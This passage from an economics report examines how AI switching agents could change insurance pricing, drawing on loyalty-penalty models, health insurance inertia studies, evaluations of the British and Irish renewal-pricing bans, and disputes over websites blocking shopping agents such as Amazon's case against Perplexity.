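| 0.5 | £345 | £355 |
| 0.8 | £318 | £327 |
| 1 | £300 | none |

When insurers must charge new and existing customers the same price, everyone pays less as agents spread, including people without agents, because an insurer that cuts its price to win agent users has to give non-users the same cut. An insurer that can charge new and existing customers differently can lower its price for newcomers without lowering it for existing customers who don't use agents.

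A single price does not guarantee non-users a lower bill. When half of customers use agents, a non-user pays about £710 over two years with a single price, compared with £667 in the market with a loyalty penalty. The single price removes the loyalty penalty, but it also removes the competition for new customers that led firms to offer discounts. Non-users pay less with a single price only when many more customers use agents. When 80% do, non-users pay about £655 with a single price and £689 with the loyalty penalty.

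The two kinds of externality also affect which market interventions customers want. Armstrong discusses when savvy and other customers agree about these interventions. With a single price, agent users and non-users both gain when another person gets an agent. With a loyalty penalty, both lose when another person gets one, so agent users have a reason to oppose anything that helps non-users escape the renewal price.

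The car-rental analysis contains a ripoff externality with slightly different arithmetic. Each rental comes with an add-on that makes the firm about $10 per customer unless the customer cancels it. Huang and Xiao calculate that if half of the customers have assistants that cancel it, the firm must raise the daily rate by $5 to break even, and non-users then pay both the higher rate and the fee. The increase is proportional to the share of customers with assistants. In the insurance example, the discount falls faster than proportionally because an agent user who leaves each year also takes up a second discount. In Huang and Xiao's simulations, sellers passed on less of the lost income than the break-even calculation implies.

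Better-informed customers can push prices up even when each firm charges everyone the same price. *Consumer Information and Firm Pricing* analyses a market in which customers search for both a low price and a product that suits them. Prices are higher when more customers know in advance how well each firm's product suits them. A likely reason is that these customers have less reason to look at rival products, so a firm can charge them more without losing them. This effect is probably small for standard motor cover, where policies differ little, but it could matter more when an agent knows its owner's tastes in phones or television packages.

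### Estimates from health insurance

Ho, Hogan and Scott Morton (2017), in *The Impact of Consumer Inattention on Insurer Pricing*, studied Medicare Part D, a public American programme in which private insurers sell subsidised drug cover. People choose a plan for a year and often keep it by default. They found that enrolees switched plans infrequently and searched imperfectly, and that high premiums were consistent with insurers profiting from this. They estimated that if everyone paid attention, then in the long run, once premiums had adjusted, the average consumer would save $1,050 over three years and the government would save $1.3 billion, about 1% of what it spends on subsidies for these enrolees.

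If insurers had competed fully for new customers, the average bill in the insurance example would not have changed. The estimated fall suggests that insurers had been keeping some of the money they made from inertia. Part D plans must also charge new and existing members the same premium, so an insurer that cuts its premium to attract people who shop around also cuts it for those who never look (a search externality).

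The estimate assumes that everyone is attentive, which would be far from true in a market where a fifth of people have agents. But according to NBER's *Consumer Inattention Leads to Pricier Medicare Part D Policies* (2015), prompting people to choose a plan again every year would cut costs substantially even if they did not pick the cheapest one. An agent that only asked its owner to choose again each year could therefore have much of the effect of full attention.

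Lower inertia can also do harm. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) compared two groups of employees at a large firm that had changed its health plans. One group had joined just before premiums changed and the other just after. Each had about 1,500 people, and their demographics were almost identical. The later group was much less likely to choose the comprehensive plan, whose premium had gone up. Many in the earlier group already had that plan, and it was now their default. In LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel put the average cost of inertia at $2,032 a year per employee.

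If the premiums had stayed fixed, helping employees choose better would have made them better off. But the premiums depend on who joins each plan. When healthy people leave a comprehensive plan, the remaining members are sicker on average, so the premium has to rise. Economists call this sorting adverse selection. Handel estimated that once premiums adjusted, a policy that reduced inertia would double the existing welfare loss from adverse selection.

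A made-up example shows how customers can lose overall even when each chooses sensibly. A comprehensive health plan has equal numbers of healthy members, who cost £1,000 a year each, and sick members, who cost £3,000, so it breaks even at a premium of £2,000. The cover is worth only £1,500 to each healthy member, and they stay out of inertia. An agent would show them that the plan costs £500 more than it is worth to them, and they would leave. The premium would then rise to £3,000 to cover the cost of the sick members. Each healthy person would gain £500 and each sick person would lose £1,000. The net loss is £500 for each healthy member who leaves, because their cover was worth £1,500 to them and cost £1,000 to provide.

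*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* finds a more favourable result for California's public insurance exchange, where four firms dominate the market. It estimates the cost of inertia at 44% of the average premium. Removing inertia would worsen adverse selection, but it would also reduce the firms' market power enough that average premiums would fall by 13.2% and welfare would rise by $902 per person a year. The gains are much smaller in markets where firms have little market power or where there is no risk adjustment, a system of payments that compensates insurers for taking on sicker members.

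The Californian result fits the example without competition for new customers, in which the saving comes out of profit. Handel's result matters most where insurers may not charge sick people more, as in much of American health insurance. Home and motor insurers set each customer's premium according to risk, so careful drivers who switch do not leave behind a pool of riskier customers who all pay the same price. In these markets, agents could worsen the sorting of customers by risk only where an insurer cannot see the difference in risk.

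### Models of markets with AI agents

Three theoretical models from 2026 include AI agents directly, but none covers renewal prices. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026), customers arrive one after another, each with a need such as a caterer for a party. A customer pays to run a series of pass-or-fail checks on a firm, such as whether it can cater for a guest's diet, and buys from the first firm to pass. Some faults show up only after the purchase. Later customers see the results, so a good firm that fails several early checks by bad luck may look so bad that nobody considers it again.

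Agents can make each check easier or check more things before a purchase. When prices are fixed, easier checks leave customers better off in the long run, partly because fewer good firms drop out of consideration. Checking more things helps if later customers can see which check a firm failed. In a simulation with 15 firms, 5,000 customers and the most thorough checks, an average of 13.3 firms were still under consideration at the end when customers could see which checks firms had failed, compared with 6.7 when they saw only overall results.

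When firms can change their prices, the paper compares cheaper and more expensive checks only in markets where all the firms still under consideration are alike. In those markets, cheaper checks never leave customers worse off, but the firms may take all the benefit. In one example, scaled up here to pounds, a monopolist sells to people who value having their need met at between £100 and £110. The firm passes the check half the time, and meets the customer's need in half of those cases. If the cost of a check falls from £10 to nothing, the monopolist raises its price from £30 to £50, and its average revenue per customer rises from £15 to £25. The extra £10 equals the saving on the check, so customers gain nothing. With many firms, total revenue can fall instead, because cheaper checks keep more competitors under consideration.

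More thorough checks can leave customers worse off even when no firm drops out. Suppose two firms can each serve a customer at no cost, and each has a 40% chance of meeting a need worth £100. A shallow check passes each firm 80% of the time, and half of those passes are mistakes. A thorough check passes a firm only if it will meet the need. With the shallow check, both firms usually pass and compete on price, so the average customer gains £32 and the firms together take £16. With the thorough check, fewer purchases go wrong, which raises the total gain from £48 to £64. But a firm that passes often has no rival, so the average customer gains only £16 and the firms take £48.

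A switching agent for motor insurance mostly makes policies easier to check. This is better for customers than an agent that reads the small print and rules out every policy but one, which could weaken competition. Lucier and colleagues' model assumes that checking takes the same effort for everyone, so it leaves out customers who don't use agents. They name uneven adoption as a subject for further work.

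*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) finds a similar result through a different mechanism. In its model, human shoppers give too little weight to quality, and an AI agent corrects this. Shoppers gain access to more products and choose better, but firms may have less need to compete on price. For some ranges of products, the higher prices outweigh these gains and leave consumers as a group worse off.

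*The Welfare Impact of Delegating Choice to Large Language Models* (Yann Delaprez and Ali Hortaçsu, 2026) studies a market in which some customers let a language model choose for them and others choose for themselves. In Huang and Xiao's summary, two firms compete once, and each charges all customers the same price. Delegation therefore moves money between the two groups when it changes that price.

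Whether prices rise or fall depends on how much weight the agents give to price relative to brand. In the earlier example, customers of insurers A and B each prefer one insurer by up to £90. If everyone chooses for themselves and each insurer charges all its customers the same price, both charge £390. If half of the customers delegate to a model that gives brand half the weight they would, insurers have more to gain by cutting prices than before, and the price falls to £360 for everyone. If the model gives brand twice the weight instead, the price rises to £420 for everyone, including customers who still choose for themselves.

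Prices are lower when the software would switch a customer to the insurer they like less for a price cut too small for the customer to accept. Both insurers then cut their prices, and since they end up charging the same, the software still buys from the one its owner prefers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes earlier work by Dai and Koh, who showed that such gaps between software's choices and people's preferences can lower market prices. Consumers can be better off even after counting any mistakes the software makes. A customer whose agent ignored brand altogether might still wish it hadn't, while everyone else benefited from the lower price.

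## Britain's ban on higher renewal prices in insurance

From 1 January 2022, the regulator, the FCA, banned British home and motor insurers from charging existing customers more than equivalent new ones. The ban is the closest real test of what happens when a market loses its loyalty penalty, although the penalty ended through regulation and not because customers had found an easier way to switch.

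### What the rule requires

According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2021), an insurer may not charge a customer more to renew a home or motor policy than it would quote the same person as a new customer through the same sales channel, such as its website, its phone line, a broker or a price comparison site. In the neighbours' example, the insurer could no longer charge one neighbour £250 and the other £410. It could charge both the same price, anywhere from £250 to £410.

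To comply, an insurer has to work out what it would charge a new customer with the existing customer's details. *Regulating Inaction* (Coen, Gavazza and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FCA did not define which details make two customers equivalent. But under the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules*, firms must not systematically discriminate by how long customers have been with them when they calculate the new customer's price. A senior manager has to confirm each year that the firm complies.

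The limit applies within a channel, so someone who renews by phone isn't entitled to the insurer's price on a comparison site. But an existing customer who actively buys from the same firm through another channel counts as new, according to *How do the rules apply to non-price setting intermediaries?*, a guide from the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars. A switching agent could therefore get the current insurer's quote from a comparison site and take it if it was lower than the renewal price.

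The FCA also changed the rules on automatic renewal for most kinds of general insurance. Some firms had let people buy online but made them phone to stop a renewal. Insurers must now tell customers, at sale and at each renewal, whether the policy renews automatically. They must also let customers stop automatic renewal without unnecessary barriers, through at least the same channels customers could have used to buy the policy.

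The FCA forecast that the pricing rule would save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion in motor insurance. It described this as a transfer from firms to customers, which assumes that insurers had been keeping some of their renewal income. MoneySavingExpert (2021), a consumer website, predicted that people who switched regularly would pay more overall. It also suggested that big insurers might launch cheap new brands, which would have no existing customers whose prices needed cutting.

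### How the FCA measured the effect

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) checked the forecast in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was judging its own rule. They collected records from 16 home insurers, with about 80% of the home market by premium, and 13 motor insurers, with about 57% of the motor market. The records cover roughly a tenth of each firm's customers from January 2019 to March 2024.

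The rule applied to every insurer at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they compared policies with different amounts of price walking before the rule. They sorted policies into about 15,000 groups, each with the same insurer, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group large enough to analyse, they used 2021 data to estimate how much the insurer's margin rose with each year a customer stayed. They then checked whether prices after January 2022 moved differently in groups with steep price walking and groups with little. Inflation should affect both alike, so a difference suggests that the rule caused it.

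This method can miss a waterbed effect. Suppose the rule cuts the average price by £5 in the half of the market where price walking was steep. In the other half, insurers that never used it no longer face rivals' cheap introductory offers, so they raise their prices by £5. The average customer saves nothing, but the comparison shows a £10 fall. The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) acknowledges that such spillovers could bias the results.

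Many insurers also told the researchers that they had changed their pricing before the deadline, which would make the measured effect too small. In the group with above-average price walking, 42% of policies came through comparison sites, compared with 5% in the other group. Prices on comparison sites may have moved differently even without the ban.

### What happened to prices

Average prices moved in the direction theory predicts, and new customers lost much of their discount. The figures below are not adjusted for inflation or differences in risk.

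| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, the gap between what existing and new customers paid fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Almost all of the narrowing came from new customers paying more. Existing customers' prices stayed roughly steady, which was a cut in real terms because inflation was high.

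Before the rule, new motor insurance customers paid £20.76 more than existing customers, and the difference grew to £109.19 afterwards. These averages hid the loyalty penalty because existing customers are on average much cheaper to insure, but had been paying about as much as riskier newcomers. The FCA had earlier found that, for a typical level of risk, new motor customers paid £285 and those who had stayed more than five years paid £370.

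Some gap remains in home insurance, and margins in both markets still rise a little the longer customers stay. Chan and colleagues attribute this mostly to which customers stay. People who choose a policy for its price tend to leave for a cheaper one, while people who choose a more expensive policy for other reasons tend to renew. The FCA's supervisors found that most breaches were technical errors and found no evidence of deliberate avoidance.

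The averages don't show how the rule affected the total bill, because repair costs and inflation rose sharply in the same years. By comparing groups of policies, the researchers estimated that the rule cut motor prices by £6.63 per policy, a little over 1% of the average price. That is £185 million a year across 27.9 million policies. If the saving lasted ten years, it would be worth about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices.

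The central estimate is therefore about two-thirds of the £2.5 billion forecast for motor, or 38% of the full £4.2 billion if home insurance is counted as zero. The £185 million is only about 15% of the £1.2 billion a year that the FCA had found some home and motor customers were overpaying. That comparison is rough, but it is consistent with most of the extra money from loyal customers having paid for other customers' discounts.

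Even the motor result is fragile. The annex reports five versions of the calculation for the whole motor market, and all five point to a fall, but only the main version, which leaves out roughly the most extreme 5% of prices, is statistically significant. In separate estimates, new customers' prices fell most, relative to other policies, in the groups where price walking had been steepest, although introductory discounts should have shrunk most in those groups. Something besides the rule, perhaps competition on comparison sites, may explain part of the measured saving.

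Prices initially fell. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, the average price of motor insurance dropped by 5.9% and that of contents insurance by 12%. But insurers had been raising some introductory prices before the deadline, so this comparison may start from unusually high prices.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the near-zero result for home insurance may reflect weaker competition, since the ten largest insurers have about 80% of the market, compared with 65% in motor insurance. In the two-year example, though, a ban saves customers money when competition for new customers is weak. The result could also be near zero because home insurers were already handing back all their renewal income. The data cannot distinguish these explanations from an effect too small to detect.

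### How insurers adapted

Compulsory excesses in motor insurance rose after the rule. The excess is the part of a claim that the customer pays, so a driver with a £300 excess who makes a £1,000 claim receives £700. A higher excess works like a fee charged only to customers who claim, and it makes a policy worth less without changing its headline price. Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the rule caused the increase. Excesses in home insurance did not change noticeably.

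The evaluation found no sign that insurers had stripped features out of standard policies. The share of motor policies that included legal cover or a hire car, for example, stayed about the same. Average payouts were stable, and the maximum payouts on home policies rose for longstanding customers. But the comparison site Go.Compare reported that the number of basic "essentials" car policies had almost tripled since January 2022. A quarter of the insurers in the evaluation's sample sold no such policies up to 2024, so it could easily have missed the trend.

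Insurers also put more customers on automatic renewal, just as the new rules made it easier to cancel. The share of home policies that renewed by default rose from 54% to 70%.

Switching changed only slightly. Between 2020 and 2022, the share of customers who did not renew, including those who gave up insurance altogether, fell from 26% to 25% in home insurance and rose from 39% to 40% in motor. Newer customers left a little more often and longstanding ones a little less often, as the FCA had expected.

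Chan and colleagues describe two ways a firm could keep charging existing customers more without breaking the letter of the rule. With brand cycling, a firm with several brands prices one low until it has many customers, then raises that brand's price for everyone and uses another brand to attract new customers. With tiered pricing, the firm relabels its existing policy as "silver" and launches a cheaper "bronze" policy for new customers.

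Coen and colleagues found strong signs of this kind of response in motor insurance. They studied 8 million enquiries from 2019 to 2023 on Compare the Market, Britain's largest comparison site for motor insurance, including every quote each customer saw. Before the rule, a policy popular with one type of customer tended to stay popular the next year. Afterwards, a policy with many existing customers became less likely to be the cheapest quote, because the insurer would have had to give any discount for new customers to everyone renewing as well.

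A newly launched policy has no existing customers, so an insurer can price it low at little cost. The third of insurers with the most existing customers went from offering roughly four policies to six, while other insurers hardly changed the number they offered.

The researchers also found that, among people who bought a policy and came back to the site a year later, the median customer would have paid 40% more by renewing than by taking the cheapest quote. Some had chosen a more expensive policy to begin with, perhaps for its features, but after allowing for that, the figure was still over 20%. If an insurer had launched a new policy in the meantime, its existing customers faced a larger gap between their renewal price and the insurer's cheapest quote.

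The FCA's *Roadmap for retail insurance* concludes from the 2025 evaluation that loyal customers no longer face the same penalty. The 40% figure is compatible with this because it compares a renewal with the cheapest quote from any insurer, so it includes price differences unrelated to loyalty. Coen and colleagues also calculated it only for the period after the rule, so it does not show how much the penalty shrank. The evidence on new policies is more troubling, since an insurer can keep a loyalty penalty without breaking the rule by selling nearly the same cover to new customers under another name.

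There are hints that the gap is growing again. In CFOtech UK's *UK insurers revisit pricing as FCA reforms bite back* (2026), the consultant Sarah Vaughan cited a 2024 EY analysis in which the ratio between new and renewal prices in motor insurance was moving back towards its earlier level. This evidence is second-hand, and a change in the mix of customers could also move the ratio.

### Ireland kept introductory discounts

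Ireland brought in a softer ban on 1 July 2022. From the second renewal onward, an insurer may not charge a customer more than it would charge an equivalent customer at the first renewal. Discounts for new customers remain legal.

Suppose the insurer in the neighbours' example still needs to collect £1,650 from someone who stays for five years.

| | First year | Later years | Total for a customer who stays | Total for a customer who switches every year |
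|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | £250 | £290 rising to £410 | £1,650 | £1,250 |
| Irish rule | £250 | £350 each | £1,650 | £1,250 |
| British rule | £330 | £330 each | £1,650 | £1,650 |

The Irish rule lets insurers raise the price only once for customers who stay, instead of repeatedly, so it still rewards people who switch every year. The British rule bans that one increase too, which removes the reward for switching.

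The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations in the Private Car and Home Insurance* (2023) compares prices with the expected cost of providing each policy. The table shows the prices implied by the review's price-to-cost ratios for a policy that costs the insurer €300.

| | New customer | First renewal | Nine or more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, 2017–2019 | €267 | €306 | €405 |
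| Home, late 2022 | €270 | €297 | €324 |
| Car, 2017–2019 | €294 | €327 | €375 |
| Car, late 2022 | €315 | €339 | €342 |

In both markets, the steep climb in prices after the first renewal largely disappeared. The bank concluded that customers who stay no longer pay a loyalty penalty. But first-time renewers still pay more than new customers for the same cover, by €27 in home insurance and €24 in car insurance, so a penalty remains under the definition used here.

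New customers in both markets still paid the lowest prices relative to cost. Before the rule, the gap between their prices and those of first-time renewers was wider, at €39 in home insurance and €33 in car insurance. New car insurance customers went from paying slightly less than their cover cost to paying 5% more. Some of the discount may therefore have depended on later price increases. The switching rate among Irish customers rose slightly after the rule, from 18.3% in the first half of 2022 to 21.1% in the second, although the bank warned that this could be seasonal. The price data after the rule cover only one quarter, and the review did not estimate what would have happened without the rule.

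### Does the result carry over to agents?

If AI agents affected prices as the British ban did, introductory prices would rise a lot, longstanding customers would pay less relative to the cost of serving them, and the average bill would fall by about 1%. This prediction rests on several premises, some much stronger than others.

The British evidence supports the premise that insurers use renewal income to pay for introductory discounts, and shrink the discounts when they lose that income. New customers' average prices rose by about a quarter in both markets, though inflation accounts for some of that. Coen and colleagues also found that in the three years before the ban, quotes rose fastest for the kinds of people least likely to shop around again, whose later renewals had been worth most. These included young drivers and owners of cheap cars. An insurer should react in the same way if it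 expects an agent to move the customer to another insurer after a year.

There is less support for the premise that agents remove renewal income the way a ban does. A ban covers every customer from the same day, including those who never open a renewal letter. Agents protect only the customers who have them, so insurers can keep charging everyone else the higher price.

The table uses the model in Coen and colleagues' paper to compare two-year bills in a made-up example. Two insurers each have costs of £300 a year, and the customers who most prefer one insurer would pay £50 more for it than for its rival. Customers buy cover for two years and do not think about renewal when they first sign up. In the second year, some shop around again, while others stay with their insurer and are willing to pay up to £400. The example assumes that insurers value next year's profit as much as this year's.

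| | Customers who shop around | Customers who stay put | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, half stay put | £633 | £717 | £675 |
| Ban, half stay put | £711 | £711 | £711 |
| No ban, agents cut the share who stay put to a quarter | £671 | £736 | £688 |

Under the ban, everyone pays the same price, and people who used to shop around pay more. With AI agents, customers who get one save £45, those who already shopped around pay £38 more, and those who still don't switch pay £19 more.

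In the model, the average bill rises under both the ban and agents, but for different reasons. Under the ban, insurers with many existing customers are slower to cut prices, which is Klemperer's fat-cat effect. With agents, more customers make an active choice in the second year, and insurers earn a margin from brand preference on each of those choices, whereas before they gave away all their renewal profit in discounts. Real motor insurance has far more than two firms, and the FCA's estimate of a small fall suggests that the model exaggerates the cost to customers. The difference in who pays does not depend on the number of firms.

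The ban and AI agents have opposite effects on switching, which contradicts another premise of comparing them. The FCA expected its rule to make much switching pointless, saving insurers between £513 million and £594 million over ten years. Agents save customers time but make them switch more often, so insurers have to pay for more sign-ups.

Using the ban to predict the effects of AI agents also assumes that insurers would have about as much freedom to respond to agents as they had to respond to the ban. British insurers had years of warning, and since 2022 they have had to justify their prices to a regulator. The spread of agents does not create such a duty. Outside Britain and other places with similar rules, an insurer could keep its old renewal prices for customers who don't use agents, and try to block agents or quote them a different price.

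Launching new policies, however, should work less well against agents than against the ban. Existing customers overpay under that tactic because they do not notice that their insurer sells similar cover for less under another name. An agent that collects every quote would find the cheaper policy if it could tell how similar the two were.

Britain's ban already applies, so an insurer that lowers the price of a policy to win agent users must give the same price to non-users who renew that policy through the same channel. It can avoid this by creating a new policy for agent users, with no existing customers. How much non-users gain from other people's agents will therefore depend on how strictly the FCA treats new brands and tiers, which it says it judges case by case.

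## Detecting and refusing agents

An insurer that is losing customers to switching agents can try to block the agents. If they cannot get quotes from its website or cancel its policies, the insurer may be able to leave its prices much as they were. But it first has to recognise them. Agent detection is a firm's attempt to tell whether it is dealing with software or a person.

Firms can use detection to block all software, to admit only the agents they have approved, or to let an agent in but treat it differently from a person, for example by showing it other products or quoting it another price. In 2026 the public disputes were about blocking and approval, which determine whether an agent sees a price at all.

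### How a website recognises an agent

The easiest agent to recognise is one that identifies itself. When a browser requests a page, it sends a short line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software making the request. An agent's maker can use the string to disclose that an agent is in control, and the site can then decide whether to respond. A digital signature is stronger evidence, because the maker attaches a code that only it can produce and the site checks the code against a published key. The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not whether the customer approved the task.

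If an agent doesn't identify itself, the site has to infer what it is from clues such as where the connection comes from, how the visitor moves around the page and whether it passes a test designed for people. This detection is unreliable, and stricter checks turn away more real customers.

A firm can also build a separate interface for agents. One emerging standard, WebMCP, lets a website list tasks, such as getting a quote, that an agent can carry out directly instead of navigating pages made for people. The firm chooses which tasks to offer and what information to send back. Coverage Cat, an American insurance broker, offers agents a separate interface, described in its *AI Insurance Search and Agent API*, and asks them, in most cases, not to operate its ordinary website.

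### Insurance websites in 2026

Insurify, an American site that compares insurance quotes, was working with AI companies well before it blocked an agent. Early in 2026 it launched what was thought to be the first insurance app inside ChatGPT, and the news briefly moved the S&P 500 index of insurers (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta’s Personal AI Agent Muse*). In March the app still gave only estimated prices, because of concerns about personal information, and sent people to Insurify's site for full quotes (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Insurify’s Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI*). The company has since added real-time quotes inside the chat.

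On 23 September, Insurify blocked Muse. It said that Muse took prices from its site but left out the limits (the most an insurer will pay), deductibles (excesses), discounts, eligibility rules and legal disclosures. "An insurance quote is an offer of coverage, not just a price," a spokesperson told Hemenway. The spokesperson added that Insurify would apply the same standard to any agent and was willing to work with Meta on a version of Muse that met its requirements for privacy, security and informed choice.

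The complaint has merit, because a list that ranks policies only by price can put a worse deal first. Suppose one car policy costs $1,000 a year with a $500 deductible, another costs $950 with a $1,500 deductible, and the driver has a one in ten chance of making a large claim in a year. The second policy saves $50 on the premium but adds an average of $100 in deductibles, so it costs the driver $50 more on average.

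Meta could fix the omission without any blocking, however, by changing how Muse presents its results, since an agent that can read a price on a page can usually read the deductible next to it. Insurify also has a commercial reason to care how agents use its site. It says in *Real-Time Car Insurance Quotes, Now in ChatGPT* that it earns a commission only if someone buys a policy based on its quotes. If Muse collected quotes from Insurify and the user then bought directly from the insurer, Insurify could earn nothing for the comparison. In its ChatGPT plugin, by contrast, Insurify supplies the quotes itself, and shoppers either go on to the insurer's site or, with some insurers, finish the purchase through Insurify.

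Both motives would lead Insurify to admit agents on its own terms. In October Insurify (2026) joined Sierra and other technology companies in an effort to shape how people buy insurance with AI. By 3 December, Insurify and its rival The Zebra had opened their marketplaces to personal agents, with conditions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026). The motives would lead to different decisions about an agent that showed every limit and deductible but sent its owner straight to the insurer to buy, since a site concerned only with informed choice would admit it and one concerned with its commission would not. No such case has become public, so it is unclear which motive matters more.

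Insurers that sell directly to the public have a simpler reason to admit agents, which can bring them customers without a comparison site or human broker. In August the insurer Plymouth Rock released a ChatGPT plugin that lets homeowners get a personalised quote and buy the policy without speaking to a human agent, as reported in *Plymouth Rock's ChatGPT quoting plugin puts the agent channel on notice* (Recamara, 2026). In October Kin, which sells home insurance directly, used WebMCP to let ChatGPT fetch its quotes. According to Beinsure's *Insurtech Kin enables WebMCP to let ChatGPT shop for home insurance quotes* (2026), customers get personalised quotes and comparisons of cover after answering fewer questions. PYMNTS reports that the insurance firm Buddy is testing quotes, purchases and payments through agents, and that the insurer Lemonade is preparing to support them.

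In *Rethinking insurance distribution*, the consultancy Deloitte expects the pressure to fall most sharply on intermediaries such as British price comparison websites, because agents that can check insurers directly may bypass them. This fits the order of events in America, where the best-known refusal came from a comparison site while some insurers were already opening up. Kin's choice to open up also fits the idea that firms with few long-standing customers have the least to lose from easier switching. But *Kin Insurance opens its quoting to ChatGPT agents* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Liberty Mutual, one of the largest American insurers, moved into AI-assisted sales before Kin did, so size alone does not explain which firms open up.

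All of these openings are for people looking for a new policy. An insurer that gives ChatGPT a quote for a new customer can still raise prices for its existing customers, and giving that quote does not help their agents cancel.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The leading legal test of whether a firm can keep out an agent that its own customer has chosen is a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. In 2025 Perplexity released a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to use a user-agent string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon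 first blocked the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order in force until the case is decided. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the appeal.

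On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The federal law punishes anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the panel had to decide who was accessing Amazon. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The browser requests a page from Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, and those servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel concluded that the Assistant is a tool and that the user is the one accessing Amazon.

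Because the law is mainly criminal, courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. The panel thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find the best price or delivery option. The panel found this harm abstract and thought it unclear how far shoppers who had chosen to use the Assistant would hold it responsible.

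The ruling covers only the two hacking laws and the facts in the record, so it does not oblige shops to admit agents. A footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead, and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter because the panel expressly left open how it would rule on a different record.

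Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and collects data from their accounts, and that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. An Amazon spokesperson compared agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a larger fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

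Perplexity argues that Amazon is protecting its advertising and its practice of steering shoppers towards more expensive products. Amazon has launched its own AI agents, and it also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). One agent's handling of passwords doesn't easily explain why Amazon would block several companies' agents, though doing so is consistent with the claim that a shop should decide for itself whether to work with them.

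Muse may have less legal protection than Comet because it runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, so Meta's machine contacts Amazon's servers. The August ruling stops Amazon from relying on hacking laws where the agent runs on the shopper's own machine (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). An insurer could therefore have a stronger claim against a cloud agent than against one in the customer's browser. Terms of service are awkward to enforce for an insurer that depends on renewals, because the customer is the one who agreed to them, and closing the account of someone who used an agent loses the customer the insurer was trying to keep.

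### Refusal at the exit

The law professor Rory Van Loo predicted in *Digital Market Perfection* (2019) that legal battles over contract exit and access to data would help determine how far automated assistants could help people search and switch. The fights over Muse and Comet are about access. A firm protecting its renewal income has more reason to obstruct cancellation than access, because an agent can get quotes from rivals without the current supplier's cooperation but often has to deal with that supplier to cancel.

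Phone-only cancellation, where customers can join online but must call to leave, is a long-standing obstacle. It takes up customers' time, and staff can offer a discount to those who get through. An agent that places calls, as Muse does, removes almost all the burden of waiting. The firm can still refuse to talk to software or insist on speaking to the account holder.

Meta has been testing human callers to supplement its AI agent, Muse. In September it let half of its employees hand some of Muse's calls to contractors, according to internal posts that Reuters saw (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Some employees warned that sensitive information could reach call-centre staff by accident. Meta said that it would release the feature only with "the proper disclosures". The article's examples of Muse's calls are booking a haircut, checking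 stock and getting quotes, so it doesn't show that the contractors can cancel a contract. An earlier Facebook assistant, M, also relied on human helpers. It never automated more than about 30% of its work, and the company closed it in 2018.

Human callers bring back some of the cost that software removes. If a contractor costs $20 an hour, a 45-minute cancellation call costs $15. That is well worth paying to escape a loyalty penalty of $150 a year, but cancelling a forgotten $5-a-month subscription would take three months to pay for itself. Since most uses of Muse are free, Meta would have to pay for the calls itself or charge users for them. A firm that allows cancellation only by phone could then keep many small subscriptions even if it lost its largest customers.

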